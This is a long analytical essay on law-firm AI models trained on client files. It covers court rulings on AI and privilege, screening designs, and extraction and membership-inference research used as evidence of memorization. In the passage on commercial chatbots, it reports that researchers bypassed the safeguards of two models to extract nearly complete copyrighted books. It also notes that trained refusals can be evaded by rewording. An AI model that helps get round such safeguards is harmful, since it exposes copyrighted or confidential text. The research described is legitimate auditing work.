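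Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell was more forgiving in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026). The plaintiff in this Colorado employment case had no lawyer and used AI to prepare. He relied on the work product rule, which protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. A party usually loses this protection only by letting an adversary get the material, or by making it much more likely that an adversary will, and an AI provider is not an adversary. The judge added that people don't give up all privacy in their email just because it passes through Google's servers. A Michigan court had ruled the same way in *Warner v. Gilbarco* a week before Rakoff published his reasons.

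Commentators are divided too. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and read it as taking privilege away from a defendant who uses an AI translator. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling. Rakoff left more room for privilege than his critics acknowledge, since he thought a chatbot used on a lawyer's instructions might count as the lawyer's agent.

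In practice, the judges' rulings are closer than their reasoning suggests. Dominguez Braswell did not let the plaintiff put V2X's confidential documents into an ordinary chatbot. The plaintiff may use an AI tool on them only if a contract forbids the provider to train on the documents or share them unnecessarily, and requires it to delete them at his request.

Such promises can be hard to check. In December 2026 a Kansas magistrate judge, Jennifer Wieland, ruled against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark. Tillman had given OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder on his hard drive that held Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but Wieland held that giving the agent access was submitting the files to it (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). A court order required Tillman to certify in writing, before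 submitting the files, that he could delete everything from the tool. He told Airbnb that he could delete his own folder but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems".

If uploading the confidential data is itself the breach, later proof that the model retained nothing doesn't undo the breach. The proof would matter only to what happens next, such as whether B's lawyers may use the model.

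Lawyers have also drawn opposite conclusions about what happens to a document in training. Fields accepts as "broadly fair" the claim that nobody can ever retrieve one document from among billions. That understates the risk, because Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of a Harry Potter novel. The defendants in a pollution case, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, argued instead that nobody can take a document back once a tool has trained on it, so the harm is permanent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas accepted this in March 2026 and barred both sides from putting any of the documents they exchanged into open AI tools. The ruling is weak evidence that removal is impossible, because the defendants filed no expert affidavit and the judge relied on the plaintiffs' failure to do more than call the argument speculative. Even if nobody can cleanly delete a document from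 a model, it may also be impossible to extract.

### What A has in common with a former client

A can't inspect the firm's model, just as a former client can't inspect a lawyer's mind. Anything A learns about the weights, the training or the logs comes from the firm, which wants to keep using the model. If the firm rents the model from a provider, it may be unable to inspect the model either, and A then has to rely on promises from both the firm and the provider.

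Leaks are also hard to notice. Suppose one of B's lawyers asks the model how to negotiate with A, and it recommends holding out until the last week. The advice may come from A's emails or from the common observation that deadlines produce settlements. The lawyer can't tell which, A never sees the conversation, and the log contains an ordinary question and a sensible answer. Lord Hope worried in *Bolkiah* about leaks that nobody could trace afterwards. A model's leaks may be harder to trace than a lawyer's, since a lawyer who repeats a secret might remember where she heard it.

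To test whether the model gives A's ceiling price of $340 million an improbably high score, someone has to enter that figure. The firm has returned the file and A doesn't have the model, so neither can run the test alone. A can't safely give the firm the figure, and a similar difficulty led Judge Weinfeld to rely on a presumption in *TC Theatre*. With a model, a court could instead have an independent expert take the file from A and a copy of the model from the firm, and report only the results. The expert should work on an isolated machine, because the test prompts would contain the secret and an ordinary system might log them.

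Courts, though, usually assume that the lawyer remembers her old client's secrets, and they ask whether she told her colleagues. B's lawyers would be using the model themselves, so the open question is whether the model retained anything from the file. Disqualification law has screens to address disclosure, but it has much less to offer on retention, which unlearning is supposed to address.

### Where a model is unlike a lawyer

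Rakoff refused to extend privilege to a chatbot partly because privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a professional "who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline". Screens also depend on those duties and the threat of discipline, more than lists of precautions such as locked cabinets suggest. Sonnenschein could forbid Cohen to discuss the case, and Cohen risked his career if he disobeyed. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about A, but someone may get past the refusal by rewording the question.

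A model can't swear an affidavit either. If B's lawyer asks the model whether it knows A's ceiling price and it answers "no", that answer is weaker evidence than the conclusory affidavits that Justice Sopinka rejected. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model may hold an answer that it doesn't give when asked.

Copying makes a model harder to isolate. A lawyer is in one place at a time, but the firm may have a backup of its model, a smaller version for laptops and several versions saved during training. A judge can learn little about one version from a test of another that trained on the file for less time. But an expert can test an exact copy of the model that B's lawyers will use, and compare the two models' digital fingerprints to confirm that they match.

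An expert can also question that copy as often as necessary, restart it after every question so that no answer affects the next, and read its output probabilities as well as its words. No judge could examine a lawyer this way. But B's lawyers would have almost as many chances as the expert to uncover A's secrets, because over several years of litigation they might ask the model thousands of questions about A, even if they never meant to look for those secrets.

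The most important difference is that developers can rebuild a model, while nobody can make a lawyer unread a file. If the firm kept a copy of its model from before the fine-tuning, it can restore that copy, and otherwise it can train a new model without the file. An irrebuttable presumption would shut out even a firm that had started again with clean data, which is a good reason not to apply one to models in general.

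Further training can also make a model start reproducing text it had memorized, as it did with GPT-4o. A model that passes a test may therefore fail the same test after the firm updates the model.

### Isolation and forgetting

The law mainly deals with confidential knowledge by isolating the person who has it. In *Kirk*, the court asked whether Sonnenschein had kept Cohen away from the case, and the Minnesota Supreme Court asked whether Fischer's information was significant. Neither test depended on how much the lawyer still remembered.

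No court in the decisions described so far accepted faded memory as a cure. Deleting its electronic records didn't help KPMG, because its staff still remembered the information. Under the Massachusetts rule, a lawyer who remembers nothing must search her files before she says so. LeBoeuf Lamb came closest to winning on this ground because its advice to the other side was years old and mostly routine, but it also gave the court undertakings. The ABA's comment on former clients recognizes that information can become obsolete with time, but that concerns whether the information is still useful, not whether the lawyer remembers it.

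Courts have reason to be wary when a lawyer says she has forgotten confidential information. Even if she is sincere, a name or a document can bring it back, and nobody can examine her memory to rule this out. Researchers can at least try to recover deleted data from a model and measure how often they succeed. A firm that relies on unlearning would be asking a judge to accept a cure without an obvious precedent, but it could offer better evidence of forgetting than a lawyer could.

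Existing law suggests the simpler solution of screening the model. The firm would block B's team from using it, keep a log to prove this, and give the team a different model that wasn't trained on the merger file. The firm needs proof of removal only if it wants to use the original model in a matter where A's secrets could help.

This is a small burden if the model was trained on one client's files. But if the firm trained the same model on files from 500 clients, some of whom would be opposed to each other, it would have to check every new matter against all 500. A large firm might then find few disputes in which it could safely use the model, which makes removing the clients' data from it attractive.

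### Screens built into AI systems

A firm can avoid most of this trouble by separating its clients' data before it trains anything. The simplest way is not to train on client data, so the model's weights can't retain the merger file. Copies may still be stored outside the weights, so the firm also needs limits on storage. If an outside provider runs the model, the ban on training is a contractual promise. Dominguez Braswell requires anyone who relies on such a promise to keep written documentation of it. A judge can review that documentation, but it doesn't show that the provider complied.

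A firm that wants the benefit of training can give each client a separate component. LoRA, the fine-tuning method mentioned earlier, makes this practical. It freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's grids of weights, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + UV$$

where *U* is a tall, narrow grid and *V* a short, wide one. Training changes only *U* and *V*. For a grid of 8,192 by 8,192, *W* has about 67 million numbers, while a *U* and *V* of width 16 have about 262,000 between them, or 0.4% as many. The software loads A's component when someone works for A, and leaves it out when someone works for B. If the firm deletes the component and every copy of it, the shared model is exactly what it was before.

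Similarly, the original protective order in *Jeffries* let a party train an AI tool on confidential documents only if it used the tool exclusively in that lawsuit, and required the party to destroy the information when the case ended.

This protection fails if the software loads the wrong component, or if an engineer merges A's component into the shared weights, which people sometimes do to make a model run faster. It may also fail through subliminal learning if the firm trains a shared model on text that A's version generated. A related design, sharded training, divides the data among several separately trained models to reduce the computation needed to remove data later.

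The third kind of screen keeps the documents outside the model and controls who can retrieve them. When a lawyer on B's case asks a question, the software looks up which files she may open, searches only those, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Because the software checks permissions first, the model receives nothing from A's file that it could repeat. If the software instead searched everything and told the model not to mention A's documents, the memo would already be in the prompt, and the model might reveal it when answering an awkwardly worded question.

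The search index needs the same protection as the documents. Many indexes store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Fields describes work by Cornell researchers who reconstructed names, dates and financial details from embeddings of corporate emails and medical records. In some tests, more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked information from the original. Access rights must also cover AI agents. Tillman's files never left his folder, but his agent could open the folder, and Wieland ordered him to move Airbnb's files where the agent could not reach them.

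None of these screens helps once the firm has trained shared weights on the merger file. A ban on training comes too late. The firm can't delete a separate component for A, because the training changed weights that every other client's lawyers also use. Access rights can keep the memo out of B's prompts, but the model may produce its contents without retrieving anything. The *Kirk* judges required a firm to put up its screen as soon as the conflict arose. A model needs its screen even earlier, before the first training step, when nobody may yet know that B will ever be a client.

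### What a judge would ask about proof of removal

If the firm nevertheless claims to have removed A's data, a judge should first ask who ran the tests. Tests by the firm's own engineers have the same weakness as the certificates under the ABA's rule. Even honest engineers may test only for what their method was built to remove. Tests by an expert whom A accepts or the court appoints would be more convincing.

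The expert's access matters as much as her independence. If she can only chat with the model, she sees only its answers. With the weights, she could also measure probabilities and try further fine-tuning, and with the training records she could find out how many times the firm trained on the file and which copies exist. Dominguez Braswell ordered the plaintiff in *Morgan* to name his AI tool within ten days, because V2X was entitled to know which system had its documents. A would need far more than a name, and a firm that refuses to provide that access shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

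The judge must then decide which risk the tests should rule out, and Lord Millett's distinction between real and fanciful risks can help. If the model had memorized the memo as faintly as Llama 3.1 70B memorized parts of *The Da Vinci Code*, the risk that B's lawyers would get it word for word by asking would be fanciful. But the ceiling price is only one number, and the answer to a single innocent question could reveal A's bargaining habits. A test for verbatim copying wouldn't cover either properly. If the firm plans to fine-tune the model again, or to give anyone the weights, the tests have to cover that too. Justice Laddie did not require the investors in the Lloyd's case to predict how a leak would happen, and A shouldn't have to either.

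No test will remove all doubt, and any that remains should count against the firm when the objector is a former client. The firm chose to train on that client's file, and it can avoid the dispute by using another model. The rule may differ for someone who was never a client, such as a company whose trade secrets another client gave the firm. In the English whisky-glass case, such an outsider had to prove that the firm's barrier did not work. An outsider challenging a model could not begin to prove its case without the model's weights, so a court that put the burden of proof on the outsider would at least have to give the outsider's expert access to them.

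## Extraction experiments as proof that a model holds a text

If the expert types the opening lines of A's memo and the model continues it word for word for a page, the firm would have little left to argue. Extraction is the most direct evidence A could hope for. A failed attempt helps the firm less, because it doesn't show that the memo is absent from the model. But a successful attempt can prove less than it seems to, since a good language model can guess a lot of ordinary text.

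### The 50-token test

In the usual experiment, researchers give the model 50 tokens of a training text, or about 38 words, and check whether it produces the next 50. In the strictest version, the text counts as extracted only if all 50 match. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard method in research and in the reports developers publish with new models.

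Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the original extraction attack on a large language model in 2021. They later found that memorization grows with the size of the model, how often a text is repeated in training, and the length of the prompt. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. They didn't know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they accepted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text that was probably in the training data.

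Most of these experiments use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. Each prompt then has one fixed answer, so the test takes little compute, but it can miss text that the model often produces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B's greedy answer differed slightly from the book, but the model had a 14.31% chance of writing the exact passage when the software picked at random among the likely tokens, as chatbots usually do.

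The tester can calculate this chance without generating anything. She runs the whole passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens to get *p*, the probability of the whole continuation. *p* is tiny unless the model gives almost every correct token a high probability. If each one has a probability of one half, *p* is less than one in a quadrillion. For *p* to reach even one in a thousand, the geometric mean of the 50 probabilities must be about 0.87.

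If the tester gives the model the same prompt *n* times, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the *Gatsby* passage, 20 tries give a 95% chance of success. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 tries for the same chance. B's lawyers might well ask the model that many questions over several years, but *p* depends on the prompt, and they don't have the opening of A's memo to type in. The formula describes the risk from someone who already has part of the text.

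Exact matching also misses near copies, though a copy of the memo with a comma missing would harm A just as much. The same paper therefore counts any continuation within five token edits of the original. There are too many of these to score one by one, and estimating their total probability by random sampling can take about 100,000 tries per passage. The paper's method instead keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough. This takes about as much computation as 20 tries, and it can underestimate the risk but never overestimate it.

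The researchers tested extraction on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, using passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in that data. Greedy decoding with exact matching extracted 0.61% of the passages. Counting every passage with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of exact reproduction raised the rate to 1.42%, and allowing up to five edits raised it to 2.57%. The rates stayed near zero for articles written after the model's training.

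The difference can be much larger for a heavily memorized book. In Llama 2 70B, counting near matches revealed 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that the exact test had missed. For one of them, the model had a 78% chance of producing a version that differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash. An expert who reports only exact greedy matches therefore gives the court a low estimate of how much the model memorized.

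### Books from commercial chatbots

In tests of 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download, most models had not memorized most books, even in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some famous ones, including the Harry Potter novel mentioned earlier. Ahmed and colleagues took mainly books that this model had memorized heavily and tried to extract them from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system a snippet from the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but the other two systems complied without this.

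One set of extraction experiments recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures count only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, which leaves little room for coincidence. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

The numbers can't be used to rank the four systems, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its refusals more than what its weights hold. The choice of books also makes the high figures unrepresentative. The experiment does prove that a commercial system with safeguards can still output nearly all of a long text.

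Models trained to chat are poor subjects for the 50-token test because they tend to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes researchers who extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through its public interface. An expert who can only chat with the firm's model may therefore find nothing even if the model holds the text.

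### Ruling out a good guess

Even word-for-word output is not always evidence of memorization. To demonstrate this, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages from the prompt. It succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen. Someone who tested only the training passages could mistakenly report an extraction rate of 70%.

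A more serious method has the same weakness. It searches for a prompt that makes the model output a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt has fewer tokens than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues loosened the success condition slightly and got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The prompt for Brunson's remark was one token shorter than the remark and contained several of its words.

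The remedy is to run the same procedure on matched controls, which the model can't have memorized. Researchers had often made this comparison informally, and Cooper and colleagues formalize it as a conformal test.

Suppose an expert wants to test one passage from A's emails. She first fixes the prompts, the scoring method and the false-positive rate she will accept, say 1%. She then collects *N* control passages, scores them and the email passage in the same way, and calculates

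$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as the email}}{N+1}$$

This is the conformal p-value, which is different from the generation probability *p*. If she has 999 controls and the email outscores all of them, the p-value is 1/1,000. If nine controls score as high or higher, it is 10/1,000, or 1%. She claims memorization only if the p-value is no higher than the rate she chose.

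The guarantee holds because an email that was not in the training data, and is otherwise just like the controls, is equally likely to take any rank among the *N* + 1 passages. Its chance of landing in the top 1% is at most 1%, so the test gives a false positive for memorization at most 1% of the time. This is true regardless of how the model works or how the scores are distributed. However, the expert needs enough controls, because with only 99 of them the test can't support a false-positive rate below 1%.

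It also covers only one passage at a time. If the merger file yields 10,000 passages and the expert tests each at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, she should expect up to ten false alarms from a model that never saw the file, so A can't win by pointing to a single flagged passage. A simple correction would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but for 10,000 passages it would take about 200,000 controls. A more practical correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged passages. Cooper and colleagues discuss both corrections but use neither, because they are interested in claims about individual passages and in overall rates.

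The test used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that OLMo 2 32B had trained on. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the model's training data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to continue it for either 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly (greedy decoding) | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Rate at which the same test flags controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
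| Probability needed to claim memorization, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that level, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

At 10 tokens, the test flags controls about 24% as often as training passages (1.84 divided by 7.54). Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be ordinary prediction, and the test doesn't show which matches those are. At 50 tokens, the model reproduces far fewer passages, but each match is much stronger evidence of memorization. The model almost never guesses 50 tokens of a new article, so even a one-in-100,000 chance of reproducing a passage is suspicious, and the longer test proves more memorization as a result.

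This test depends on the controls. A control article from 2024 may quote an older one that the model was trained on, and Cooper and colleagues found training text in 12 of their 5,000 controls. Most of these scored very high, which raised the threshold for counting other text as memorized. When the researchers removed them, the measured memorization rate at the strictest setting rose from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contaminated controls would therefore help the firm. Controls that are harder to predict than A's file would help A, because they lower the threshold and make ordinary text look memorized.

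Neither side should pick the controls alone, because each has documents the other lacks. The best controls for A's emails are probably other emails that the same executives wrote in the same period and never sent to the firm. For the lawyers' memo, the best controls are probably memos that the firm wrote on similar deals and kept out of training. Both sets may contain standard clauses that were also in the training data, so the expert has to check for overlap.

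### Memorized but out of reach

A court will often care about one document rather than a sample of passages. To test a single book, Cooper and colleagues compare a book from the training data with a later book by the same author. They move a 50-token window through both books and score every position. Then they remove quotations of older works from the later book, because the model may have memorized those. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, their control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". They use the highest remaining score in the later book as the threshold for the older one.

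For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Although these probabilities are tiny, no original passage in the newer books exceeded them. Large parts of three older books did. *The Da Vinci Code* had the largest share above its threshold, at 68.5%, followed by *The Hunger Games* at 53.3% and Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* at 31.3%. Raising the thresholds 100,000-fold reduced the shares only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the result doesn't depend on borderline passages.

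The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to this comparison. Neighboring windows share most of their words, so they are not separate draws from a larger population, and the threshold is only the highest score that one control book reached. A book by the same author is a sensible but imperfect control. An expert who used this method on the merger file could report how far A's memo scored above a similar memo, but she couldn't give a false-positive rate.

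Cooper and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of extractable memorization. A passage must exceed its threshold and be nearly certain (they use 95%) to come out within a realistic number of tries. If the limit is 100,000 tries, *p* must be at least about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* mentioned earlier is the share that passes this test word for word, and allowing small edits raises it to 18.7%.

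If A's memo scores far above its controls but the model has only a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of generating it, A has good evidence that the weights encode the memo, but not yet that B's lawyers could get it by prompting the model.

The fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data, but only one of its passages exceeded the threshold. Training on a text doesn't guarantee that the model memorizes a measurable amount of it.

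### Text the model was never trained on

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a model's ability to complete a text word for word doesn't prove that the text was in its training data. The researchers identified 151,598 sequences that a model had memorized, removed them from the training data and trained the model again. The new model could still complete some of them word for word. When the researchers repeated the retraining on the same filtered data, each new model could complete about as many of the removed sequences, but often different ones.

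Cooper and colleagues reply that the researchers did not remove near-duplicates. The filtered data could still contain the same passage with different punctuation, for example, and a model that learned the passage from that version has memorized it. They add that a claim of memorization always depends on a particular procedure and its controls. If one procedure can't separate memorized text from predictable text, another may.

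The reply successfully defends extraction as evidence of memorization, but it is less helpful on where the model got the text, which matters in a dispute over confidential data. Suppose the model recites a paragraph of A's memo, but the firm had reused that paragraph in advice to three other clients. The model holds the wording, but may have learned it from a file that the firm was free to use. A should therefore rely on passages that appear nowhere else in the training data, and the firm should have a chance to point to another source. Because the same text can appear in several files, the firm also can't cure the problem by deleting one copy of an email that 20 replies quote.

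### Files that a model saw only a few times

The pretraining data may contain many copies of a famous novel, as well as thousands of web pages that quote its popular passages. The merger file appears only in the fine-tuning data, and the firm may have trained the model on it only a few times. Experiments on fine-tuning are therefore a better guide to the firm's model than experiments on novels.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other training examples. Some appeared once, and others up to 50 times. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on the mixture in three passes. Then they gave each model the text that came just before each secret and checked whether it produced the secret.

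To isolate the effect of repetition, they also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It produced none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, 90% at ten times and 98% at fifty. The number of repetitions needed differs between models. In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B produced 64.4% of the secrets that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of those, but it produced 61.7% of the secrets that appeared fifty times.

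So A and the firm should count how often a secret appears in the file, not how many files there are. The $340 million figure might be in one board paper, or in twelve drafts of that paper and thirty emails that quote it. Based on Noor and colleagues' numbers, this could be the difference between almost no extraction and almost certain extraction. Anyone with the training data can easily get the count by searching for the figure.

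Their results may exaggerate the risk, because one of the training tasks was to find and list the personal details in a text, which gave the models practice in writing out exactly this kind of secret. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* avoids this problem. It uses German hospital discharge summaries and masks the personal details in the part that the model learned to write, leaving them only in the part it read. Frequency still affected how much the models memorized.

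Planted secrets are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that how a tester embeds a secret in the surrounding text greatly changes the risk, and that planting more secrets can sharply increase memorization. An expert who plants a thousand fake prices in a copy of the merger file may therefore measure a risk that she partly created by planting them.

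However, the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. Larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions to do it, according to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025). So when a model with two billion parameters does not produce a secret that appeared in one training record, that is weak evidence that a model with 70 billion would not produce it either.

Experiments on LoRA fine-tuning also conflict. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* found models fine-tuned with LoRA highly resistant to extraction, even with a looser definition of success. But Noor and colleagues used LoRA for all four of their models and still extracted most of the frequently repeated secrets from three of them. Repetition probably explains much of the difference. In any case, the firm can't rely on its use of LoRA to rule out extraction.

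In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), researchers planted sequences in DNA data and fine-tuned several models on them. Evo, a large model fine-tuned with LoRA, reproduced every planted sequence in three real genomic datasets, even those inserted only once. A simpler model reproduced about 10% at low repetition and between 88% and 100% at high repetition. These percentages don't carry over to a merger file, because DNA has a four-letter alphabet and is very unlike legal prose. But the Evo result refutes any general rule that a single appearance is safe.

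Studies seem to disagree about whether models memorize unusual text more or less easily. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports that sequences of rare words are harder to memorize than sequences of common ones. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), planted strings of rare tokens were the easiest to memorize of the three kinds tested. The two results are probably compatible. *Memory Dial* ranks sequences by the probability the model assigns them, which starts lower for rare words. It also found that adjusting training to encourage memorization improved the rare sequences the most. Rare text may therefore gain the most from training but remain improbable in absolute terms, so only a comparison with controls would reveal the gain.

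*Train Once, Answer All* also found that increasing a rare string's appearances from one to sixteen only doubled its measured risk. This suggests that the first appearance already leaves a sizable trace, even if nobody can yet extract the string.

### Real medical records

Hospital records may be the closest published comparison to a law firm's files. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to make diagnoses, using 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System that still contained the patients' details. They then prompted the model with part of each record. Across 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers checked each item against the patient's record.

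Some items in that total are weak evidence of memorization, because a model can guess some ages from the rest of a record and easily predict the name of a doctor who signs hundreds of reports. A more worrying finding came from reading 200 of the outputs that overlapped most clearly with the records. These contained 98 sensitive details outside the standard categories, such as a history of substance use or a family trauma, and 30 protected items that the automatic detection tool had missed. A firm that runs a similar tool over its files before training will probably miss some secrets too, especially those that don't look like names or numbers, such as A's bargaining habits.

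Li and colleagues also measured how often the model copied 30 consecutive tokens of a record. With a 50-token prompt, it did so in 2.29% of cases, and the same model before fine-tuning never did. With a 500-token prompt, the rate rose to 28.17%, but the original model's rate also rose, to 7.24%, perhaps because hospital notes are full of standard phrases. The longer prompt therefore reveals much more memorization, but about a quarter of the matches could be prediction. An expert who gives the firm's model ten pages of the merger file and asks for the eleventh would also need to run the test on the model from before it was trained on the file.

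In a second model, memorization was already rising sharply by the third or fourth pass over the records, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. At the seventh pass, the model copied 30-token stretches in 7.53% of cases, and three more passes raised this to 11.61%. Stopping when performance peaks therefore limits memorization, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found, but a firm that trains its model to be as useful as possible will go well past the point where memorization begins.

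Later training may not remove what the model has memorized. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on exam questions after it had trained on clinical guidelines, the rate of 50-token matches with the guidelines fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models tend to forget examples from early in pretraining unless they see them again. But the merger file would be among the last things the firm's model learned, because fine-tuning comes near the end of training. The survey adds that text memorized in fine-tuning often survives the training on human feedback that may follow.

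### A secret of a few tokens

The Wikipedia experiment showed that even a 10-token match is weak evidence that a model holds the text. The price that A most wants to protect is only a few tokens long, so A needs a test designed for short secrets.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) studied models that can fill a gap anywhere in a text, not only write from left to right. Two of these models were fine-tuned on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Someone who had the emails with the personal data blacked out could recover 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of the missing email addresses and phone numbers as someone who used only the text before each gap. One model filled in 40.5% of the missing email addresses correctly.

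Parties to a lawsuit often exchange redacted documents. If A had to hand over the board paper with the price blacked out, B's lawyers would have an almost perfect prompt for extracting the price. The fact that the firm's model writes from left to right protects A less than it seems to, because anyone who can read the model's probabilities can try different prices in the gap and see which makes the whole page most probable. Wang and Asokan note that this kind of ranking also strengthens extraction from ordinary models.

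The expert can use the same procedure as a test. She lists 199 other prices that A might plausibly have set and uses the model to rank all 200. If the true price comes first, the conformal p-value is 1/200, or 0.5%. But this p-value is valid only if the true price was no easier to guess than the others, and a round number close to the rival's market value would be easier. So she should also rank the prices with the model from before the firm fine-tuned it. If that version ranks the true price, $340 million, 90th and the fine-tuned version ranks it first, the firm will struggle to explain the change as a lucky guess.

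A high rank doesn't mean the model will state the price when asked. Noor and colleagues calculated a similar ranking score for their planted secrets and checked how well it predicted which ones the models would produce. The predictions scored 0.689 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gap between holding a text and producing it gives A some protection for a long memo but very little for a price, because B's lawyers could try every plausible figure in an afternoon.

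## Membership tests and the value of finding nothing

Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data, can find traces of a text even when nobody can get the model to reproduce it. In the dispute over the merger file, A could use the test to challenge a firm that says it left the file out of training or later removed it from the model. The firm could cite a test that found no trace of the file in its defense.

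### How a membership test works

The simplest test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text *x* of *T* tokens:

$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss on a text suggests that the model was trained on it. But any competent model has a low loss on a standard governing-law clause, whether or not it was trained on A's copy. Testers therefore adjust for how predictable the text is. One simple adjustment, zlib, named after a compression program, divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, because repetitive text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, because a text that wasn't in the training data is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

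A better adjustment subtracts the loss of a reference model that wasn't trained on the text. If both models predict the text easily, it is probably just an easy text, but if only the tested model does, that model was probably trained on it. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, extends this to many reference models. The tester trains some of them with the text and some without it, then checks which group's range of losses better fits the tested model's loss.

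The tester also has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a hit. A loose threshold catches more training texts but also flags more texts that the model never saw. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced LiRA and argued that testers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The true-positive rate, or catch rate, is the share of training texts that the test catches. Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A test can have a good AUC but a very low catch rate at a strict threshold, because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including those too loose to support an accusation.

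### Early tests that detected the date

The first membership tests on large language models seemed to work well, but a classifier that used no language model beat the best of them on a popular benchmark, WikiMIA. The benchmark took its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events after 2022. The best published test caught 43.2% of the training texts at a 5% false-positive rate. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) caught 94.7% with a classifier based only on which words each page contained.

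"Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models" shows that guessing which texts were in the training data, without looking at the model, beat the best published results on all eight datasets tested. On one dataset, the rule was to guess that a scientific paper was in the training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. The published tests may therefore have been detecting when a text was written, or what it was about.

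Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed most of this difference by drawing the two groups of texts from the original training and test splits of the same dataset. They ran five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except code. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) made a similar comparison and concluded that Min-K% had been distinguishing between time periods.

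Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. The models were trained on an enormous dataset only about once, which leaves little trace of any single text. The unseen texts also overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia passage appeared in that data.

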